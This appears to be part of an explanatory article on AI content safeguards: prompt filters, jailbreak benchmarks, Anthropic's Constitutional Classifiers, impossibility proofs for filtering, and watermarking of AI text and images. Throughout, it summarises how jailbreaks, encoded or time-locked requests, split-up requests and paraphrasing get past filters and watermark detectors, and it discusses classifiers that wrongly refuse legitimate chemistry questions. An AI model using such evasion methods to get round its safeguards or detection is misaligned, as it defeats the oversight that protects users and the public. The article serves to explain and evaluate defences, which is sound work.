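Prompts are harder to match than photographs because a user can completely reword a request. The same word can also appear in a threat and in a question about computers. Prompt filters therefore range from word lists matched by spelling to trained models that classify prompts by meaning, and a service can combine them.

### Banned words and patterns

The simplest filter searches each prompt for words on a list. If a service bans "kill", it refuses a user who asks how to kill a frozen computer process but allows a threat such as "you won't live to see the weekend". If the filter matches the letters anywhere in the text, it also blocks "skill". A misspelling is a different string, so it needs its own entry. Adding more words catches more threats, but it also blocks more harmless prompts because most words have innocent uses.

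A pattern rule describes a family of strings, much as a YARA rule does for malware. An operator could write a rule that blocks "kill" unless "process" or "program" follows within a few words. A question about how to kill a process would then pass. But "kill the lights" would still be blocked, and a threat that doesn't use the word "kill" would still get through, because the rule compares only characters and their order. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences for language models, says that such rules need little computing power and make decisions that are easy to explain, but warns that they may fail against attacks that depart from known patterns.

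Microsoft used word blocks in March 2024, after one of its engineers, Shane Jones, complained to US regulators and the company's board that its image generator made it too easy to produce offensive and harmful pictures (O'Brien, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, 6 March 2024). By 8 March the generator was blocking "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis (The Decoder, *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator*, 2024). It also blocked the misspelling "pro choce" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*). Either someone had added the misspelling or the matcher tolerated small errors.

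None of these phrases is harmful. Microsoft blocked them because of the pictures the model reportedly drew in response, so the list also stopped anyone who wanted to illustrate an article about the abortion debate. The model could still draw the same things in response to other prompts, and The Decoder reported that violent car-crash scenes remained a problem. Checking the finished pictures would have addressed Jones's complaint more directly.

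### Similarity to stored examples

An *embedding* is a long list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text or picture, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. An operator can store the embeddings of known attacks and measure how close each new prompt comes to them. The usual measure for two embeddings *u* and *v* is their *cosine similarity*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *uᵢvᵢ* / ( √(Σ *uᵢ*²) × √(Σ *vᵢ*²) )

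The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. If a stored attack is (4, 3) and a new prompt is (3, 4), their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and the product of their lengths is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.90, the prompt matches. Lowering the threshold blocks more prompts because higher scores mean closer matches. With an image hash, lowering the threshold blocks fewer pictures because the threshold is a distance.

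A filter that compares a prompt's embedding with those of stored harmful prompts can catch a reworded copy that a word list would miss, because swapping one word for a synonym usually moves the embedding only slightly. It can also flag a harmless prompt that shares a topic with a harmful one. For example, a nurse's question about the signs of an overdose may have an embedding close to that of a stored request from someone who wants to cause one. The filter also misses attacks that are unlike any stored prompt.

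The safety filter released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 computed an embedding of each generated image and compared it with 17 fixed embeddings of concepts, each with its own threshold. If the image was too close to any of them, the user saw a black picture. Three further embeddings represented depictions of children, and a match with one of those made the 17 thresholds stricter. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how the filter operated from its public code.

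The developers had published the embeddings of the filter's 17 phrases but not the phrases themselves. With white-box access, the researchers recovered 15 of them exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the filter let through violent images, including violent images of children. It also missed some sexual images.

The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 images, none of them sexually explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Pictures of Trump happened to have embeddings close to one of the forbidden concepts. Nobody could have predicted this from reading the 17 phrases, while it is easy to see why a ban on the word "kill" blocks a question about computer processes.

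The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the phrases to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accepted that concern as valid but thought the drawback of hiding them was too great, because companies building on the model couldn't tell that they needed a separate filter for violence.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from many labelled texts, so it doesn't need a stored example close to the prompt. Some classifiers are small models trained only for this job, such as Meta's Llama Guard. A company can also use a general-purpose language model to check whether a text is harmful. Either kind should distinguish the computing question from the threat if it has learned to use the rest of the sentence.

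An *input classifier* reads the prompt before the model answers, and an *output classifier* reads the answer. Checking the answer can expose a harmful request that looked innocent, but the results depend partly on the model being protected. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that output filters rarely flagged harmless exchanges, largely because the models had been trained to refuse harmful requests. When that training failed, the filters did not reliably catch the harmful answers.

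Classifiers are less sensitive to wording than lists are, but rewording can still change their verdicts. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gives examples in which slightly paraphrasing an answer, without changing its meaning, switched a classifier's verdict from safe to unsafe or the reverse. It proposes training the classifier on sets of paraphrases so that it gives them similar scores. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested four filters, including OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, on 1,879 unsafe prompts and 18,790 disguised versions of them, and found that the filters worked less well on the disguised versions.

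### How prompt filters perform in tests

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues tested nine defences against jailbreaks in 13 configurations, using nine kinds of attack on a small open model, Llama-3-8B. Some attacks used fixed prompts, some needed white-box access to the model, and others revised their prompts during the attack.

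Without any added defence, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. With a defence added, the average ranged from 13.5% to 30.3%, depending on the configuration. Two configurations, including one that flags improbable text, did at least slightly worse than no defence. Success rates also varied greatly by attack. One automated attack, which spreads its request over several turns of conversation, succeeded 91% of the time against the unprotected model and at least 85% of the time against 12 of the 13 configurations. The best configuration reduced it to 64%.

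These success rates also reflect the model's own refusals. Llama Guard, used as an input filter, let about 70% of the attacks through, but the model refused many of those, so only 22.7% succeeded. The success rate would be much higher if the same filter were used with a more compliant model.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers, including specialised classifiers and general models such as GPT-5.4. It used prompts prepared in advance and not adapted to any filter. The results are therefore a better guide to how filters handle a user who copies a known trick than to how they handle one who keeps trying new ones.

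Among the best filters, Qwen3Guard, a specialised classifier, detected 94.9% of undisguised harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts. The general model gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones. The specialised filters were typically about five times faster. But the test left out borderline requests, and zero errors in 300 prompts is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.3% makes about 30 wrong flags for every right one.

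Detecting jailbreaks involved a much harder trade-off between misses and false positives. In the table, Lakera Guard is a specialised detector, and the other three are general models.

| Filter | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless requests in jailbreak form wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |

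Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors respond more to the form of a jailbreak than to the harm in the request. The detectors therefore work like a signature that matches a style of writing. This is less damaging than the 81.9% figure suggests, because few people phrase an ordinary question as a jailbreak, and an operator might be happy to block those who do. It would matter more on a service for novelists or security researchers, whose legitimate prompts can look strange.

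Every kind of filter missed some attacks. Of the 19 filters tested on one type of disguise, 17 caught less than half of the prompts. Newer or larger general models mostly flagged fewer harmless prompts by mistake than their predecessors, but they seldom caught more attacks, so a company can't assume that upgrading the model will improve its filter.

The ranking also changed with the task. In *prompt injection*, text from an outside source contains instructions meant for the model. A specialised detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of these attacks with 0.3% false positives, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the researchers had asked the general models to look for harm, so asking them to look for injected instructions might narrow the gap.

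Test prompts can contain clues that inflate a filter's score. A small model from the French company Mistral, used as a filter, at first detected about 97% of the harmful prompts. The researchers were suspicious because another Mistral model had written 380 of them. After they had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the filter's score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores hardly changed. The filter had apparently been responding to the other Mistral model's writing style.

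Fixed tests probably overstate how well most filters work, because attackers who adjust to the defence in adaptive tests have broken many published defences, some within hours of release.

### Training a filter from a few attacks

Antivirus companies responded to changing malware partly by updating their lists faster. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tried something similar for jailbreaks. They assumed that some attacks would get through and asked how much a company could learn from the first few it notices.

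Researchers took six kinds of jailbreak and gave the defender as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each kind. The researchers trained a filter on these variants and on harmless prompts. They tested it on three target models, using new attacks of the same form and altered versions that the filter had not seen.

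The best method retrained a Llama Guard classifier on the variants. Given one example of each kind of attack, it reduced the success rate by an average of 99.6% for familiar attacks and 93.6% for unfamiliar versions. If 500 of 1,000 attacks had succeeded before, about 2 familiar ones or 32 unfamiliar ones would still succeed.

Peng and colleagues also tested pattern rules written by a language model and a simple classifier that used embeddings. With one example of each familiar attack, the pattern rules cut the success rate of those attacks more than fifteenfold. When the attacks changed, the rules lost much more of their effect than the retrained classifier did, and the embedding classifier also weakened noticeably.

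Much of the classifier's success came from the generated variants, which in effect let it recognise a whole family of attacks rather than a single one. When the researchers retrained it on the observed examples alone, about 12% of all the test attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants.

The "unfamiliar" attacks were still altered versions of the six known kinds, so the 93.6% doesn't show how the filter would handle a completely new kind of attack. Wrongful refusals rose only slightly, but the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, which probably helped keep the increase small. The method also requires the company to notice a successful attack soon after it happens. That may be good enough when an attacker needs many answers over several weeks, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it is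 little help when a single answer could cause serious harm.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers for cases where waiting for the first successful attack would be too risky, chiefly requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

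The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of prompts and answers of both kinds, and other steps translate, paraphrase and disguise them to produce training data for the classifiers. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting to collect real examples. The permitted categories help train the classifiers not to block acceptable chemistry questions.

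Anthropic reported two main tests of different versions of the system. In the first, it invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a field. The attackers knew the system's general design and received some feedback on their answers, but had no access to the classifiers. Over an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none of them got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

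The second test used an improved version aimed at chemical weapons. Automated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model with only its usual safety training, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. This version was practical, but the paid attackers had not tried to break it, so neither test showed that one system could be both usable and resistant to determined attackers.

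A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), came much closer. It addressed a weakness in the earlier design: an output classifier that sees only the answer can miss harmful content whose meaning depends on the question. The new design replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt, and dropped the separate output classifier.

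This was more robust but cost half as much again to run, so they added a cheaper first check. In the final version, that check is a *probe*, a simple formula that reads the numbers the protected model computes internally while it writes. Because the model has already done this work, the probe costs almost nothing. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combined the two scores:

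*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The next table compares the versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
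| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs 3.5% as much to run as the earlier classifiers. If those classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 test, the final system would add roughly 1%.

There is weaker evidence that the final system is harder to break than the others. If it were as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one serious vulnerability about half the time. Even at the earlier system's rate, they would do so about one time in nine. The figures support Cunningham and colleagues' claim that they cut the cost without an obvious loss of protection, but finding a few more vulnerabilities could change the ranking.

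The paid testers also did not represent the most capable attackers. They did not find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The paper gives no separate result for outside experts attacking that version.

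The refusal rate of 0.050%, or one in 2,000 requests, comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic in the background. Some of the refused requests may have been dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower. But if dangerous requests are much rarer than one in 2,000, most of the refusals were mistakes. These mistakes probably affect mainly people with legitimate questions about chemistry or biology, since Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions.

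Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past a filter this way may receive faulty instructions. Defenders cannot depend on this effect, because a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

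### What the impossibility proofs assume

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no improvement in training can make these filters reliable. The first of its three arguments resembles Cohen's proof about viruses. It applies when a filter must decide whether a program in a prompt or answer would behave in a forbidden way. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can always decide this correctly. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, though judging what real programs will do is still difficult.

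The second argument applies to answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can follow any instruction to rewrite its answer in a reversible code, and that the user may know the code while the filter does not. It also assumes that a coded version of a forbidden text should count as forbidden, because the user can decode it.

Now suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. A weather report is permitted, say, and some dangerous text is not. There is a reversible code that turns the dangerous text into exactly that weather report. The filter can't rule out that the user and the model are using this code, so it would have to forbid the weather report as well. The same reasoning works for every permitted text. If *P* is the set of permitted texts and Σⁿ the set of all texts up to length *n*, then

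*P* = ∅ or *P* = Σⁿ

In other words, a filter that meets these conditions must block everything or nothing.

The proof counts a text as forbidden if *any* code could connect it to something dangerous, however unlikely it is that anyone is using that code. No sensible operator would adopt that standard. Real models also make mistakes when they apply complicated codes. As Glukhov and colleagues note, the result doesn't strictly apply to filters that check the prompt as well as the answer, since the user would have to give the instruction to use a code in the prompt. An exchange classifier checks both, but it still has to recognise the instruction.

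The third argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. A filter that judges one conversation at a time can't detect this, even if it judges every piece correctly. The user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together, so this helps a knowledgeable attacker more than a novice. Glukhov and colleagues suggest treating this as a computer security problem, by monitoring users and limiting what each user or tool can access. A very strict service could accept only approved prompts, or an agent only approved commands, but this would make them much less useful.

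*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) derives a related result from the difference in computing power between a model and its filter. Companies want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects. The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve. If a prompt hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, a model with enough time can solve the puzzle and read the request, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

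For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and it shows only that at least one model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, since it has to solve the puzzle and then follow the instructions it finds.

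A similar result holds for filters on answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies only where the harm itself is hard to recognise, as in a business plan with damaging consequences that nobody can easily foresee.

Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing contrived weaknesses. People had considered one flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain a theoretical curiosity before a thief exploited it in 2016 and took more than $60 million. Their warning is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, especially as models become better at long calculations. But the proofs contain no estimate of how often real users could carry out such an attack, and a filter that stops 95% of the jailbreaks people try is still worth running.

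The proofs also leave room for filters that read a model's internal workings, as Anthropic's probe does. Ball and colleagues' main conclusion is about filters without that access, and Glukhov and colleagues set aside methods that use it. If a model had decoded a hidden request, a probe might detect the result without having to do the decoding. Nobody has proved that it always would, but neither proof rules it out.

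## Watermarks and other marks of origin in AI output

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a generator puts into its output so that a detector can recognise the output later. It shows only where the content came from, whereas a hash list or prompt filter helps a company decide whether content is harmful. A detector would give the same result for a birthday card and a faked photograph of a politician taking a bribe if both carried the watermark.

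A watermark detector looks for a pattern that the generator adds to everything it makes. Unlike a hash list, it needs no record of individual items, so it can recognise a picture that nobody has seen before. But this works only if whoever runs the generator adds the mark, and the people who trained the abusive models that the IWF found on a dark-web forum have no reason to do so. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) also points out that marking is hard to enforce on open models, which people can run themselves.

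A company could instead store everything its model writes and search those records for matches. This would amount to a list of known AI output, but Dathathri and colleagues object that it would mean keeping every user's conversations.

### Marking text through word choice

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Many of these choices make no difference to the reader, so the software can make them follow a pattern that serves as a watermark.

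*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to watermark a model's text. Before choosing each token, the software hashes the previous one and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured tokens and the rest. It then raises the scores of the favoured tokens. In the researchers' main sensitivity test, this multiplied the odds of a favoured token by about 7.4. If only two words were possible and they were equally likely, favouring one would raise its chance from 50% to 88%. The effect almost disappears when only one word fits. If "Obama" had a 99.9% chance of following "Barack", it would still have a 99.3% chance even if every alternative were favoured.

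Someone who knows the rule can repeat the division for each token of a text and count how many were favoured. The test is

*z* = (*g* − *pT*) / √(*Tp*(1 − *p*))

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *g* is the number of them that were favoured, and *p* is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours at each step. A person who knows nothing of the rule will use favoured tokens about *pT* times by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number, so *z* shows how many standard deviations the count is above what chance predicts.

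Suppose the software favours half the vocabulary and 65% of the words in a text are favoured, counting each word as one token. A 200-word text then has 130 favoured words, 30 more than the 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 7.07, so *z* is 30/7.07, or 4.2. A 50-word text with the same share has a *z* of only 2.1.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a *z* threshold of 4, which in theory wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. Only the 200-word text passes it. Lowering the threshold to 2.1 would catch the 50-word text but also flag about one unmarked text in 60. Because *z* grows with the square root of the length, a text with 65% favoured words needs about 178 words to reach 4, and one with 55% needs 1,600.

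The researchers tested the detector on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each. Roughly 80% of the tokens were favoured, and the detector identified 98.4% of the texts. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, such as passages the model recited from memory.

The false-positive rate is less certain than the formula implies. A repeated phrase gets the same result each time, so repetitive human writing can score high by accident. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that the *z*-test is an approximation that produces more false positives in practice than the theory predicts.

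### How SynthID-Text differs

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities and chooses between them in a knockout tournament, instead of raising the scores of favoured words.

The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens, four in the published experiments, to produce a random seed. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a contest between candidate tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", there are two rounds, and the model's four candidates are "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". In the first round, "grey" scores 0 and the other two words score 1, so "overcast" beats one "grey" and "windy" beats the other. In the second round, which has new scores, "overcast" scores 1 and "windy" scores 0,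 so the software writes "overcast".

A detector with the key can recalculate the scores of every token in a text and average them:

Score = (1/*mT*) Σₜ Σₗ *g*ₗ(*xₜ*, *rₜ*)

Here *m* is the number of rounds, *T* is the number of tokens, and *g*ₗ(*xₜ*, *rₜ*) is the score of token *xₜ* in round *l* with seed *rₜ*. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average more because tournament winners tend to have high scores. If all the candidates are the same word, the tournament has no effect, so predictable text is as hard to mark as with Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method.

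SynthID-Text has an advantage in writing quality over watermarks that raise the scores of favoured words. Raising those scores changes the model's probabilities, and a strong mark can push the model towards words that fit less well. In the standard form of SynthID-Text, each word is as likely as it was before, averaged over all possible seeds. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Using a 30-round tournament to choose each word slowed a small model by 0.57%.

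The detector can also leave texts with unclear scores unclassified, which lowers coverage but keeps the error rate low among the texts it classifies.

### Marking pictures with an encoder and a detector

SynthID-Image adds its mark after the generator has finished the picture. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to the pixels, and a second, the detector, looks for them. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that the system has marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

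The formula for training the two networks is

minimise E[ ℓ(*D*(τ(*F*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*D*(τ(*x*)), −1) ], with *d*(*x*, *F*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

The encoder *F* turns a picture *x* into a marked copy, and τ is a randomly chosen edit, such as compression or a change in brightness. The detector *D* should output +1 for the marked copy and −1 for the original, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output. E is the average over many pictures and edits. In the condition on the right, *ε* is now the largest visible change allowed in the marked copy. A higher limit would make the mark easier to detect after editing but also easier to see.

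The encoder can also hide a short message, for example to show which company's generator made the picture. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, can store 136 bits.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 ordinary edits, including rotation, compression, colour filters and added text. They set the detection threshold to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures on average when each edit was at its most severe. SynthID-O found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of the edits varied at random, and 99.72% at the most severe settings. The best of the seven rival systems found 90.62% and 83.37% in the same two tests. SynthID-O's weakest result was 98.06%, for severe combinations of edits.

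These are very good results, although Google tested its own system and chose the edits. As in Amazon's scan, most flags could still be wrong on a platform where very few pictures carry the mark. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security against deliberate removal is impossible, so they try to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

### The EU's marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video those systems produce. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

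A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, describes how companies can comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. Companies that sign it promise to do their best to make their marks impossible to remove (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

The code requires at least two kinds of mark on most content, usually a watermark and signed *metadata* (information attached to the file). Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, the code requires one only for text longer than 200 tokens. That limit is close to the 178 words the earlier example needed to reach a *z* of 4, though a weaker mark would need much more text.

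Companies must also provide a detector, in principle free of charge. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code allows only specialists to use less reliable methods, including the detection of text watermarks. This makes it harder for an attacker to test altered texts until one escapes detection. It may also leave an ordinary reader, or a student accused of using AI, unable to check the result.

Each company's detector recognises only that company's mark, so someone checking a text of unknown origin might have to try many detectors. By 2 February 2027, companies that have signed the code must make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared service. But if 20 independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, about 18% of those texts will match at least one. A shared service would therefore need a much stricter threshold for each detector.

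There is no agreed test yet for whether a mark of origin is good enough. Garina points out that companies will at first use their own methods to judge their marks.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic's Claude models launched on or after 2 August watermark their text, and Anthropic has since extended the watermark to many older models. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide, according to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The watermark contains no information about the user or the conversation.

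Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several kinds of text in which the mark is weak or missing. Short passages contain too few word choices. Factual writing and code often allow only one correct word, although code comments leave more room. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of someone's essay, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and there may be too few corrections for the detector to find anything. The document also says that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation by someone else can remove the mark.

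The detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil-society groups can apply to use it. Businesses that have to check marks on their own Claude output can also apply. Anthropic plans to widen access.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm the watermark on Claude Fable 5.1 without the key. He used a published test that checks whether a model's choice between words shifts with the text just before it, as it should under a keyed watermark. The test found nothing in ten versions of the experiment, although it did detect SynthID-Text on a model he had marked himself. When he changed one detail of how the software handles repeated text, the test no longer detected the mark, which was still there. A negative result from this test therefore doesn't show that a watermark is absent.

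A redesigned test found a shift in Fable 5.1 and none in two Claude models that were then unmarked. Under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, the result was inconclusive because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and had refused some versions of the requests more than others. An unmarked open model also showed a shift as large as Fable's. But after Anthropic began marking the two other Claude models, one of them showed a similar shift without refusing any requests. A real watermark is therefore the most likely explanation. The tests don't show how often Anthropic's detector is right, and outsiders would need access to the detector to measure that.

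### Paraphrased text

A paraphrase can keep the meaning of a text while replacing many of the word choices that carry the watermark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026), Tamim and Khan asked whether text watermarks would be reliable enough to use as evidence in a US court. They tested Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method, a variant called Unigram that always favours the same tokens, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. For each method, they generated 30 watermarked texts and had a small language model without the watermark key paraphrase them repeatedly. After discarding paraphrases that changed the meaning too much or the wording too little, they had 846 valid runs.

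| Method | Marked texts missed before any change | Detected marks lost after paraphrasing | Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 21 of 30 (70%) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 (83%) | 41 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 24 of 30 (80%) | 58 of 59 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

The sample is small, though the losses look overwhelming. Only 200 of the 846 runs started from a text in which the detector had found a mark, and those 200 runs paraphrased only 20 original texts.

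The miss rates before paraphrasing were probably high because every text was only 50 tokens long and the first two methods used a *z* threshold of 4. If the software favours half the vocabulary, a 50-token text needs 40 favoured tokens, or 80%, to reach that threshold. That is about the average share in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' own test, so many properly marked texts would fall just short. A 200-token text would need only 129 favoured tokens, or 65%.

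The SynthID-Text result also depends on the settings. The detector did not classify texts with scores within 0.03 of 0.5, and all 24 of its misses were in that range. Since unmarked text averages about 0.5, a human text had to score only slightly above average to count as marked. Scores vary more by chance in short texts, which may explain some of the false positives. A detector that adjusted its threshold for text length could avoid many of them.

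The 70 to 83% miss rates in these tests shouldn't be taken as estimates for a page of text from Claude or Gemini, because deployed systems differ from those tested. Tamim and Khan did not test Google's own version of SynthID-Text, and Anthropic hasn't published the settings it uses for Claude. The EU code doesn't require a mark on texts as short as 50 tokens, and Anthropic warns that very short passages may not give a reliable signal.

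Paraphrasing weakens detection more generally. Tamim and Khan cite a larger evaluation by Liang and colleagues (2025), in which SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99.8% on unchanged text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. Another paraphraser brought the detection rate of every method in that evaluation below 30%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that a stricter form of their watermark would survive if an attacker who knew the rule changed 200 tokens out of 1,000. This suggests it can withstand light editing, but a paraphrase can change far more than a fifth of the tokens.

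Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the mark, and says it's then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrote it, but much less convincing if another language model did.

### Traces that nobody planted

Image generators also leave faint patterns by accident, for example in the colours or fine detail of their pictures. Researchers have trained classifiers to identify the generator from these traces, often with more than 90% accuracy on unaltered images. In principle, this could work even for generators whose operators refuse to add a watermark.

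Yao and Juarez (2025), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, tested how well 14 of these methods withstand attack, using pictures from 12 generators. In a removal attack, the attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier no longer attributes it to its true source. In a forgery attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier attribute the picture to a different generator of the attacker's choice.

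Attackers with white-box access to the classifier could often remove the traces more than 80% of the time, and those with black-box access more than 50% of the time. In several cases, ordinary compression, resizing or blurring was enough to hide the traces, according to the University of Edinburgh, where both researchers work. Forgery was harder, but half of the generators were vulnerable to it. None of the 14 methods was both accurate and robust against every kind of attacker.

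Someone could use false attribution to blame a company for an abusive picture that its generator never made. False attribution can also happen without deliberate forgery. The classifiers in this study had to choose from a fixed set of generators, so when alterations hid a picture's true source, they named another one, typically with low confidence. They would presumably also misattribute a picture from a generator outside the set. An investigator would need a classifier that can return "unknown", and even then the result would be better used as a lead than as evidence against a company.

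The same edits that defeated some of these methods barely affected SynthID-O. The studies used different pictures and tests, but the gap is unsurprising because Google trained its encoder to make a mark that survives editing, whereas the accidental traces were not designed to do so.

### What a present or absent mark proves

If a detector finds Claude's mark in a text, Claude probably helped produce it. The mark can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If Claude translates a person's Polish article into English, it chooses every English word, so the translation carries the mark even though all the ideas and reporting are human. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own press releases could end up with text that looks AI-generated. A person may also have added false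 or harmful sentences after Claude finished.

A rarer explanation is forgery, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be able to forge text watermarks. Tamim and Khan add that a model trained on another model's marked output can inherit traces of the mark, so a detector might attribute its text to the wrong company. For images, Gowal and colleagues suggest requiring a second match, against stored descriptions of pictures the generator made. A forger would then have to copy the mark and also produce something close to a recorded picture. However, the company has to keep a growing database, and false matches become more common as it grows, as they do with a longer hash list.

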